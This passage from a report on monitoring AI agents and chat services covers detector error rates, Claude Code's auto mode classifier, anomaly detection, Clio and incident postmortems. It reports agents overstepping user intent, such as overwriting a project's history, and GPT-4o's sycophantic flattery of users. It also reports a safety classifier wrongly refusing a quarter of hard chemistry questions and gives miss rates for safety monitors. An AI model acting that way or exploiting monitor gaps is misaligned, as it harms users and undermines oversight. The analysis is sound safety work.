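| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

If the data had been split at random, metadata would have looked good enough for real use. The ATBench results come from random splits because ATBench sessions don't share tasks.

TrajAD's main test used the same 13 tasks as its training. When its developers left one subject (tasks in simulated physical environments) out of training and tested on it, the F1 score was 83%, compared with 84% when the subject was included. The share of faults it located correctly fell further, from 53% to 38%. However, the faults in every subject came from the same procedure, so the model may have learned to recognise how that procedure damages a trace.

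### Ordinary work that looks like an attack

Zavrak's XGBoost detector caught 92.7% of the attacks in RAS-Eval and flagged 7.1% of the normal sessions, the lowest false positive rate of any detector on that dataset. If one session in 10,000 is an attack, the detector's precision by Bayes' rule is about 0.13%, or about 770 false alarms for each attack it catches.

A detector can also flag too many harmless traces to be useful at any base rate. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a security-focused language model on about 81,000 examples, including 35,026 synthetic traces. The finished model answered 74% of multiple-choice security questions correctly. On traces, it labelled 9 of 15 attacks as malicious, but also 10 of 15 harmless traces (66.7%). It labelled all the others suspicious, so it cleared none. With only 15 harmless examples,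 the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%.

The false alarms included ordinary work. When an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, the model labelled it "data exfiltration". It labelled another agent's work attempted "privilege escalation" when that agent copied some code, tested it and installed it on a trial server. Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which was about attacks. Telling the model that most business workflows are harmless, and showing it examples, made no difference. Del Rosario proposes retraining with equal numbers of harmless and malicious traces but hasn't yet tested this.

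### Synthetic faults and scarce real ones

Most of these studies used faults that researchers or language models had invented, because real ones are hard to get. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a tool for debugging a company's agents, explains that the company's data was confidential, that production logs don't record which step introduced an error, and that labelling by hand is expensive and subjective. *CatchBench* (2026) plants a known fault in a real trace, so that at least the surrounding steps are authentic.

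As in the tests on single answers, planted faults may be too easy to spot. GPT-5 created Trajectory Guard's anomalies by inserting one to three bad steps into each good trace. In one example, an agent arranging a phone contract suddenly searched for new apps to download. Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity, since the test may measure how well one model detects another's idea of a fault. For TrajAD, human reviewers checked 500 traces and agreed with the fault's category in 96% of cases. That supports the labels, but it doesn't show that real agents make the same mistakes.

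Simulated customers can also distort the results. When Naagarajan and Streif changed only the language model that played the customer, the AUROC of their text-embedding detector fell from 0.81 to 0.55, while that of the activation-based detector rose only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.81. A text-based detector that works with simulated customers may therefore fail with real ones.

A detector can learn from successful runs alone, without examples of real faults. In the customer-service tests, Naagarajan and Streif combined three signals this way and got an AUROC of 0.859. Using labelled failures to adjust the weights raised it only to 0.862. The approach was less successful for attacks. Zavrak found that training a detector on normal sessions first didn't reduce the number of labelled attacks it needed. With a tenth of the labels, the AUROC on RAS-Eval was 0.80 at best, compared with 0.94 with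 all of them.

### Choosing which traces to read

A detector that is too inaccurate to raise alarms can still help staff decide what to read first. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using theirs this way. At a false positive rate of 10%, 25% of the runs it flagged would be actual failures if one run in 20 failed, and 6% would be if one in 100 did.

*Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) tested whether simple rules could choose useful traces without calling a language model. The rules look for customers who rephrase a request, ask for a human or say thank you, and for agents that repeat themselves, make failed calls or get stuck in loops. From existing traces of simulated airline and retail customers, the researchers picked 100 with these rules, 100 with at least ten messages from the customer, and 100 at random. Three experts judged whether each trace gave a developer enough evidence to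 suggest an improvement, without knowing how it had been chosen.

| Selection method | Useful traces | Useful among successful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 82% | 67% |
| At least ten customer messages | 74% | 50% |
| Random | 54% | 41% |

The signals were clearly better than random selection, but their overall lead over the length rule could be due to chance. They may have a real advantage among successful tasks, where the experts found problems such as policy violations and inefficient tool use. But each group had few successful tasks, and the experts often disagreed about borderline traces.

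More than half of the random traces were useful, partly because 37% of them came from failed tasks. In a service where nearly every task succeeds, far fewer traces would be useful, and the test doesn't show how much the signals would help there. The rules also don't test whether an answer is true. A customer who thanks the agent after being told the wrong return period would trigger the satisfaction signal, which the researchers use to find examples of good service.

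## What operators report from monitoring live traffic

Operators of live services have the real traffic that most laboratory tests lack, but they don't know which of their interactions are faulty. Their published figures are therefore a better guide to how much a monitor flags than to how much it misses. The few estimates of missed faults are based on either a few dozen real cases or invented ones.

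### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google runs a platform on which companies can deploy their own agents. In September 2026, its Agent Anomaly Detection, which looks for agents that depart from what they are supposed to do, was in private preview, open only to customers who applied. It works alongside an older monitor, Agent Threat Detection, which looks for known signs of attack, such as connections to internet addresses with a bad record, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

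Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Statistical checks and small machine-learning models scan the logs and traces and pick out unusual sessions.
2. A language model reads each of those sessions, decides whether it shows a threat, and explains its verdict.
3. A closer analysis looks at individual tool calls within the session and at how their arguments changed.

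Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives the example of an agent with a tool that lists a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. This may cause no error and break no rule, but the pattern is unusual. With 5,000 items, the agent would make 50 calls in a session that might normally need two or three, and a simple count of calls would detect that.

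A count can't show whether anything is wrong. A warehouse manager doing a stocktake and a competitor copying the catalogue could both read all of it with the same calls in the same order, though only the manager has a good reason to. The second layer has to use the rest of the conversation to distinguish them, and that may not contain enough information.

The built-in detectors cover five kinds of problem: unsafe use of tools, abuse of permissions, failures that spread or loop, agents that abandon their assigned role, and runaway use of computing resources. None of these categories covers a wrong answer about the return period for headphones. Google is working on a way for customers to describe their own anomalies in ordinary language and test the new rules on past traffic. Those rules might cover some errors of that kind.

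The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down but can't stop a refund before the money leaves. Each finding goes to a security dashboard with a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions. To use the system, the operator has to record the text of prompts and answers, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

Google Cloud's overview gives no recall, precision or false positive rate for the system. *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's published test of one part, a detector for sessions that waste tokens. The detector looks for users who request an enormous amount of text in one reply, agents that keep rewriting their last answer without returning to the source material, and users who ask for endless variations. It runs about two minutes behind the conversation.

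Google's engineers simulated reviews of legal documents, using sessions that were routine, demanding but legitimate, or deliberate misuse. With the new detector, the system caught 76% of misuse sessions, up from 29%, with no additional false alarms on the demanding sessions. Including those sessions made the test more realistic, because a lawyer with a stack of contracts also uses a lot of tokens. But this result doesn't show how many false alarms there were before, and it doesn't rule out rare new ones. If the test had 100 demanding sessions, the detector could still add a false alarm to as many as 3% of such sessions in live use.

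### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on the user's computer. By default it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow the action instead, and unlike Google's monitor, it acts before the command runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design and gives error rates on real traffic.

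Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip the classifier, and so do edits inside the user's project. For most other actions, a language model first decides whether to block, answering yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the same model gets the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or the tools' results. Adding those made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter transcript is easier to judge. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

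Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history.

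A false positive rate of 0.4% is tolerable here because a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the task. Claude Code calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and if no user is available, it stops.

Even a low false-alarm rate per call adds up over a session. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. If 0.4% of harmless calls set off the classifier and each session had 26 harmless calls that reached it, about 10% of sessions would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁶). Gusto's false-alarm rate may be lower, but someone would have to read the blocked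 calls to find out.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer to measuring how many flags are real. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A language model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had requested it. Where users had approved actions by hand, 6.3% of flagged sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

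Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't establish that auto mode is safer, although Anthropic presents them as evidence that it is. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode (0.072% of all sessions against 0.063%). People may also choose different modes for different kinds of work. Even after a first filter, the model classified at least nine in ten flagged sessions as containing no serious unintended harm.

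### Flag rates in a chat service

Anthropic also uses classifiers to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls them constitutional classifiers because they learn from examples written to fit a list of rules, or constitution. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an earlier version refused 0.38% of live traffic, which they considered an obstacle to using it. The newer version flagged 0.05%. In a service with a million interactions a day, that would reduce daily refusals from 3,800 to 500.

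They measured the lower rate in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic but its verdicts have no effect on users. This is a good way to learn how many alarms a detector will raise before anyone has to deal with them. This deployment also showed that the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

Much of the saving in computation comes from a cascade. In an intermediate version, a small classifier processed all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the total computation because it processed so much more traffic. The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which cut total computation by a further factor of eight.

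A low average false positive rate can hide a high rate for a few users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the earlier version, reports false positive rates for harmless chemistry questions. The rate was 1.5% on questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% on the much harder questions from GPQA. If one interaction in 1,000 were a question of that difficulty, the classifier would wrongly flag 260 of these questions per million interactions. That would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate, but a working chemist asking such questions would lose about one answer in four. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

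### How few real faults the recall figures rest on

The table puts the live figures together. A dash means there is no figure to report.

| Monitor | Traffic | Share flagged | Share confirmed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's staff | 10,000 tool calls | 0.4% of harmless calls | – | In normal use, the agent tries another way |
| Auto mode, Gusto | Sessions since mid-May 2026 | About 10% of sessions | – | The agent tries another way |
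| Safety pipeline, manual approval | Sessions from May and June 2026 | – | 6.3% of flagged sessions | A model graded the harm |
| Safety pipeline, auto mode | Sessions from May and June 2026 | – | 2.4% of flagged sessions | A model graded the harm |
| Earlier constitutional classifiers | Live chat traffic | 0.38% | – | Refusal |
| Newer constitutional classifiers | Live chat traffic | 0.05% | – | Nothing, since this was a shadow deployment |

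No row has both a share flagged and a share confirmed, so an outsider can't work out how many real faults any of these monitors finds per million interactions. The confirmed shares also depend on an LLM judge, which can make mistakes.

As for recall, Anthropic has published four estimates of the share of dangerous actions that auto mode's classifier misses:

| Dangerous actions | Number | Missed |
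|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in a study of testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks planted in real coding sessions by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | – | 7% |

Anthropic changed the classifier between the first two tests and the last two, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the only row with real faults has the highest miss rate, 17%, and by far the fewest cases. The classifier missed about nine of those 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, since Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious.

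The 52 cases are also a selected group, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. They exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to detect. A recall figure may not hold for the next model either, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

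### Looking for problems that nobody has listed

All of these monitors have some description of what to look for. An operator that wants to find unexpected problems can instead group its traffic and see what turns up. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It works in five steps:

1. For each conversation, record attributes such as the language and the number of turns. A language model writes a short description of others, such as the topic.
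2. Turn one of these descriptions into an embedding, and group similar conversations with k-means clustering, which assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
3. Have a language model read examples from each cluster and write a title and summary.
4. Arrange the thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing help down to narrow ones.
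5. Show the result as a map that analysts can colour by size, growth or other attributes.

The shop's smartwatch questions would appear on such a map as a new, fast-growing cluster. Clio assigned 94% of about 19,500 invented conversations with known topics to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so running it on a million conversations a day might cost around $490 a day if cost grew in proportion.

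Anthropic's staff can use the map without reading customers' conversations, because Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that describes each conversation has instructions to leave out private information, and so does the model that summarises each cluster. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. Finally, another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private details, including anything that would identify a small business or village. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, the final clusters contained no private information.

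Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than a mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, describes the final check as a score from 1 to 5 that a language model assigns. The model can assign the wrong score.

Anthropic has used Clio for three kinds of safety work. It found and banned a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, a pattern that was invisible in any single conversation. It watched for unexpected uses around product launches and major world events. It also checked its existing classifiers, whose scores can be shown on Clio's map. A classifier that flagged many conversations in a cluster about pest control for tomatoes would probably be too strict on that subject, while one that flagged hardly any in a cluster that plainly broke the rules would be missing violations.

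The same design makes Clio poor at finding rare faults. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum cluster size. With 100 faults in a million interactions, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten, too few to form a cluster even if they were all alike. Clustering by topic also groups right and wrong answers together, so the wrong answer about headphones would end up in a large, ordinary cluster about returns.

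Grouping failures instead of topics addresses the shop's problem more directly. Google's AQuA, a free program for agent operators, searches live sessions for recurring failures and traces them to the agent's source code. InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) reports a replay of 32 sessions with an agent whose tasks included seat selection. Before the developers changed the agent's instructions, it bypassed seat selection in 15 sessions and left out dietary preferences in seven. After the change, it bypassed seat selection in two and left out dietary preferences in none. The faults had originally affected nearly half and over a fifth of the sessions, so a person reading a handful would have noticed them. Zero failures in 32 sessions is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

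### Agents that watch for anything strange

*Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes engineers at Anthropic who took a less structured approach. They assigned a Claude agent to each component of a software system and told it to be "obsessively focused" on that component's health. Each agent, which they call a superfan, can read its component's logs and measurements and looks for anything unusual. The engineers kept their conventional alarms but say the superfans notice subtle and new problems that those alarms can't.

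They were watching software such as a queue for code changes, whose healthy behaviour varies less than a chat agent's answers. The quoted account gives no count of true or false alarms, and an open-ended instruction to find something strange could produce many false ones. If 20 superfans each checked their component once an hour, with a 5% chance per check of reporting a harmless oddity, the team would get 24 false alarms a day on average.

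Congdon, a software engineer who has worked on monitoring since 2023, built a prototype that gives the agent less freedom. One agent reads a service's code and plans what to measure after a particular change. An ordinary program carries out the plan, and a second agent investigates anything the program flags and calls a person if necessary. Congdon found that this gave much cleaner signals and used far fewer tokens than letting an agent watch continuously. Part of the gain probably comes from checking after changes, since changes to live systems cause most outages (about 70%, according to a Google figure Congdon quotes). Congdon says the approach has good precision and recall, but doesn't publish numbers, and adds that improving it takes a large set of labelled examples.

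A monitoring agent's permissions also matter. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that works in the channel where engineers discuss failures, using playbooks drawn from the team's past incidents. It can diagnose a problem and call for help but has only read access, so a mistaken diagnosis wastes the engineers' time without changing the system.

### What users do after an answer

Operators can record when customers respond to an answer by clicking thumbs-down, repeating or rephrasing the question, asking for a human, complaining, or leaving. These signals cost little and don't depend on a language model's judgement, but each has its own bias. Google added a service for collecting ratings to its agent platform in July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

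Only a minority of users rate answers, and their ratings can reflect things other than correctness. For example, a customer may give a thumbs-down to a correct refusal of a refund. Suppose customers give a thumbs-down to 5% of faulty answers and 0.2% of normal ones. A million interactions with 100 faults would then produce five true alarms and about 2,000 false ones.

Other reactions are just as ambiguous. A customer who sends the same question twice may have had a bad connection. A customer who rephrases it may have left something out the first time, and one who leaves may have got the help they needed. The rules in *Signals*, which rely partly on such reactions, helped to choose which traces to read, but only in a test with simulated customers.

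Until recently, Claude Code asked users to approve many actions, so it provides some figures on how real users behave. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a command or make a similar change, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Users evidently consider some requests more carefully than others, so an approval is better evidence for some kinds of request than for others.

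A user's approval is very weak evidence that an action is safe. In the study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Users reject 3% of ordinary requests, so as a rough estimate, a rejection multiplies the odds of danger by about 4.5 (13.6/3), while an approval reduces them by only about 11% (86.4/97). The true figures could be better, because the testers might have taken more care with their own projects. But if users do reject only about one dangerous action in seven, a collection of known faults that relies on their rejections will miss most dangerous actions.

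User behaviour is more useful in aggregate, where a CUSUM chart can detect a rise in thumbs-down ratings. The operator then has to rule out causes unrelated to the answers, such as a redesigned page with a larger button. The chart won't show problems that users can't recognise.

### Reading what nobody flagged

Operators can easily measure from live data how much traffic a service has, how many alarms its monitors raise and how long staff spend on them. Measuring precision takes a little more work. Suppose a monitor flags 500 of a million interactions in a day. If reviewers read a random 100 of those 500 and find ten real faults, precision is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 18%. The review takes a little over three hours, and the result implies that the monitor caught about 50 faults that day.

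To estimate how many faults the monitor missed, someone has to read interactions that it didn't flag. The near misses, which scored just below the threshold, are a good place to start. Suppose the monitor caught 50 faults, and reviewers find five more in a random 1,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged interactions. There are then about 50 faults among the near misses, so the monitor's recall is at most about 50%.

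That is only an upper limit, because faults with low scores don't show up among the near misses. If the reviewers also read 1,000 of the remaining 989,500 interactions and find no faults, the fault rate in that group could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or nearly 3,000 missed faults. Recall could then be below 2%. To lower the limit on missed faults to 100, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 interactions without finding a fault, which would take 1,000 hours.

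An LLM judge could read the 30,000 first. If it flagged 1% of them by mistake, people would have 300 to check, which would take ten hours. But the judge will miss some faults too, and if it misses the same ones as the monitor, the audit will overestimate the monitor's recall. The reviewers can correct for this by also reading a random sample of what the judge passed, as in prediction-powered monitoring, although the sample has to be large when faults are rare.

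Operators also have to decide whose conversations to read. Tamkin and colleagues point out that people share sensitive information with AI systems, and that reading conversations all day can be repetitive and distressing for staff. An operator can limit an audit to customers who have agreed to it, as Anthropic did with its coding sessions, but those customers may use the service differently from the rest.

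Random audits work best on common faults that draw no customer complaints and trigger no detector alarms. If 0.5% of the shop's questions are about returning opened audio equipment, a random sample of 1,000 interactions will include about five of them. A reviewer with the full returns policy at hand could see that all five answers give the wrong number of days.

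## Incident reports: which signal found the fault, and how late

A few companies have published accounts of how they found faults that their monitors had missed. In most of these accounts, people noticed the fault before any monitor did, and the operator took from a few hours to several months to find the cause. The delay should ideally run from the start of the fault to when the operator recognised it, but many accounts give only the date of the fix.

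### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes three separate bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025 and made some of Claude's answers worse.

The earliest fault was a routing error. Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once. From 5 August, the routing software sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made this much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

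Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the original request, so one user could get a long run of bad answers while another saw none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. That share is not very surprising, because when 16% of requests are misrouted, someone who starts two conversations has a 29% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.84²). At 0.8%, it would take about 45 conversations to reach the same chance.

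On 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips caused a different fault. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so an answer to an English question might include a Thai greeting, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. In an early notice, which the software developer Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the company said Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours.

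The remaining bug affected how the software chose each token. Serving software usually discards unlikely tokens before it draws one at random. It ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches, for example, 99%. This ranking is slow because Anthropic's models run across many chips, so the company used a shortcut called approximate top-k. It was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but after a code change on 25 or 26 August (the account gives both dates), it sometimes dropped the most likely token.

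This does more harm when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token. If the shop's agent could open a reply with "Yes", "You" or "Sure", losing "Yes" still leaves two good openings. If it is copying an order number and gives the right digit a probability of 99.9%, losing that digit leaves only wrong ones.

The shortcut failed only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Ordinary rounding differences between batches rarely matter unless two tokens are nearly tied, but this bug could remove a token that was clearly the most probable. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether the engineers had debugging tools on.

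Anthropic had seen a related symptom in December 2024, when its software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, and had added a workaround. Engineers later traced the symptom to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, which they fixed in August. They then removed the workaround, which had also hidden the fault in the shortcut. They reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, and then replaced the shortcut with an exact ranking.

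### Why the tests missed them

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing their reports from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. This caution had some basis because, as Willison remarks, complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

Before a release, the company ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the system by hand, and gave it to a small group of users. These checks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes one malformed line may see the error message and fix it, and a benchmark that scores only the finished program then records a success.

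Anthropic also says that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, and misrouting lowers its chance on a question by 10 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, that affects eight questions, and the model gets about one more wrong. At 16%, it affects 160 questions, and the model gets about 16 more wrong. That lowers its score by 1.6 points, when the standard error is about 1.3 points. Even these drops appear only if the test questions pass through the same router as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

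Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis, because Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't reported. The engineers needed faulty conversations to reproduce the bugs, so they depended on users who sent feedback. The reports were confusing, because each bug had different symptoms and occurred at different rates on different platforms. Misrouting, for example, peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change, which had seemed routine.

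Automated counts could have revealed at least two of the bugs without anyone reading a conversation. If the log records the length of each request and the type of server that handled it, a program can count the short requests that reach the long-context servers. That count should be close to zero, so even 0.8% of traffic would stand out. Counting the answers that contain unexpected alphabets could have revealed the stray characters. If ten answers in a million normally contain Thai letters, a day with fifty in a million would be an obvious change. After the incident, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

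The token-selection bug would have been harder to monitor. Software could check on every request that the most likely token survived the ranking, as it always should. But the check itself might have made the bug disappear, because the bug changed when debugging tools were running. Recomputing a sample of the rankings afterwards on another kind of processor seems safer. Anthropic's test code for the bug gave correct results on ordinary CPUs.

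The first public explanations were incomplete. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a running status notice, described two bugs on 9 September and credited users' detailed reports with helping to isolate them. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the affected models, and a full account of all three bugs followed on 17 September.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

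On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests showed slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits for most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April Anthropic restored it to high.

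An anomaly detector would have added little here, since Anthropic had made the change deliberately and told users about it in the program. But the company didn't know how much users would mind. To find out, it could have kept a random share of them on high effort for a few weeks and compared how often each group rephrased requests or abandoned sessions.

The change on 26 March contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. To reduce the cost of resuming old sessions, Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once when a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted older reasoning again on every later turn. Suppose Claude had decided not to edit a file because another program reads it, and the developer resumed the session after more than an hour away. The decision and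 its reason could vanish after the next turn, and Claude might then edit the file. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

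Cache misses, a conventional operational signal, might have revealed this bug much sooner. Servers cache input they have already processed so that the next request in a session needs less processing. Deleting reasoning changes the input, so the server cannot reuse the stored work. In a session with 100,000 tokens of history and 1,000 new tokens per turn, a server with a working cache processes about 1,000 tokens each turn, but after a complete cache miss it processes all 101,000. Anthropic believes such misses explain why some users also complained that their usage limits were running out too fast. A chart of cache misses in recently resumed sessions would probably have shown a rise on the first day.

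On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with it. Users had been complaining for weeks about other changes, so engineers investigated by removing lines from the instructions one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. One of these evaluations found the fault, showing a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

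A drop of that size is hard to detect. If a model's success rate falls from 80% to 77%, an evaluation needs about 2,900 independent tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, but an agent's results vary so much between runs that an evaluation with a few hundred tasks could easily miss the drop.

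As in 2025, the changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Early reports were again hard to distinguish from normal variation. Anthropic plans to have more staff use the exact version customers have and to release such changes gradually.

### Good ratings for a bad update

Both of Anthropic's incidents produced complaints, but a fault that pleases users may not. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first short account of the problem.

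OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model in training for the kind of answers that got a thumbs-up, and users tend to favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before launch, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company's release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI trusted the users' response and launched the model.

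The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, about three days after launch, early usage, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect and began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. However, the first warning had come from people before the launch.

Thumbs-down ratings could have stayed flat or even fallen. Once a company trains a model to get good ratings, those ratings become a poor way to check whether the training went wrong. A direct test would be to ask the model the same question several times, each time with a different opinion from the user, and count how often the answer follows the opinion. The shop could do this with a jacket that isn't waterproof, by having one simulated customer say it surely is and another say it surely isn't. OpenAI said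 after the rollback that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

### Faults that anyone could see

Obvious faults get attention much faster. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce nonsense, and Gizmodo reported that users were posting screenshots of it. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) explains that an update had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. On some graphics processor configurations, this step produced slightly wrong numbers, which turned into words that made no sense together.

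OpenAI's first notice already mentioned reports of unexpected responses, and seven minutes later the company announced that it had identified the issue. The service recovered within a day. The account doesn't give the bug's start time or the share of answers affected, so nobody outside the company can calculate the exact delay. An automated monitor could have used a healthy copy of the model, running on different hardware, to compute the perplexity of a sample of answers, which would be very high for nonsense.

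On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok spent several hours giving false information about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa to users who had asked about other things. One was a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day. Users detected the problem, and heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI didn't explain how the change initially went unnoticed.

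Software can detect this kind of change without evaluating the answers. Before each request, or every minute, it computes a hash of the prompt and compares it with the hash of the last version the company approved. Changing even one character gives a different hash. The check would fail if the person who made the change could also approve it. The operator would then need a semantic signal, such as the distance between the embeddings of questions and answers, which is large when a question about baseball gets an answer about South African politics.

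A fault that garbles only a small share of answers can persist for longer. In January 2026, Amigo AI found garbled text in about 0.1% of messages for customers served from one region. In status notices reproduced by Pingoru (2026), the company attributed the problem to a hardware fault combined with a change of character format in the prompts, which altered how the text split into tokens. Testing the new prompts on healthy hardware might have found nothing. About a day and a half after the company announced a first fix, the problem was much rarer but not gone, and engineers had moved the traffic to another region. Counting garbled messages separately for each region should have made the fault stand out.

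### A word that became too common

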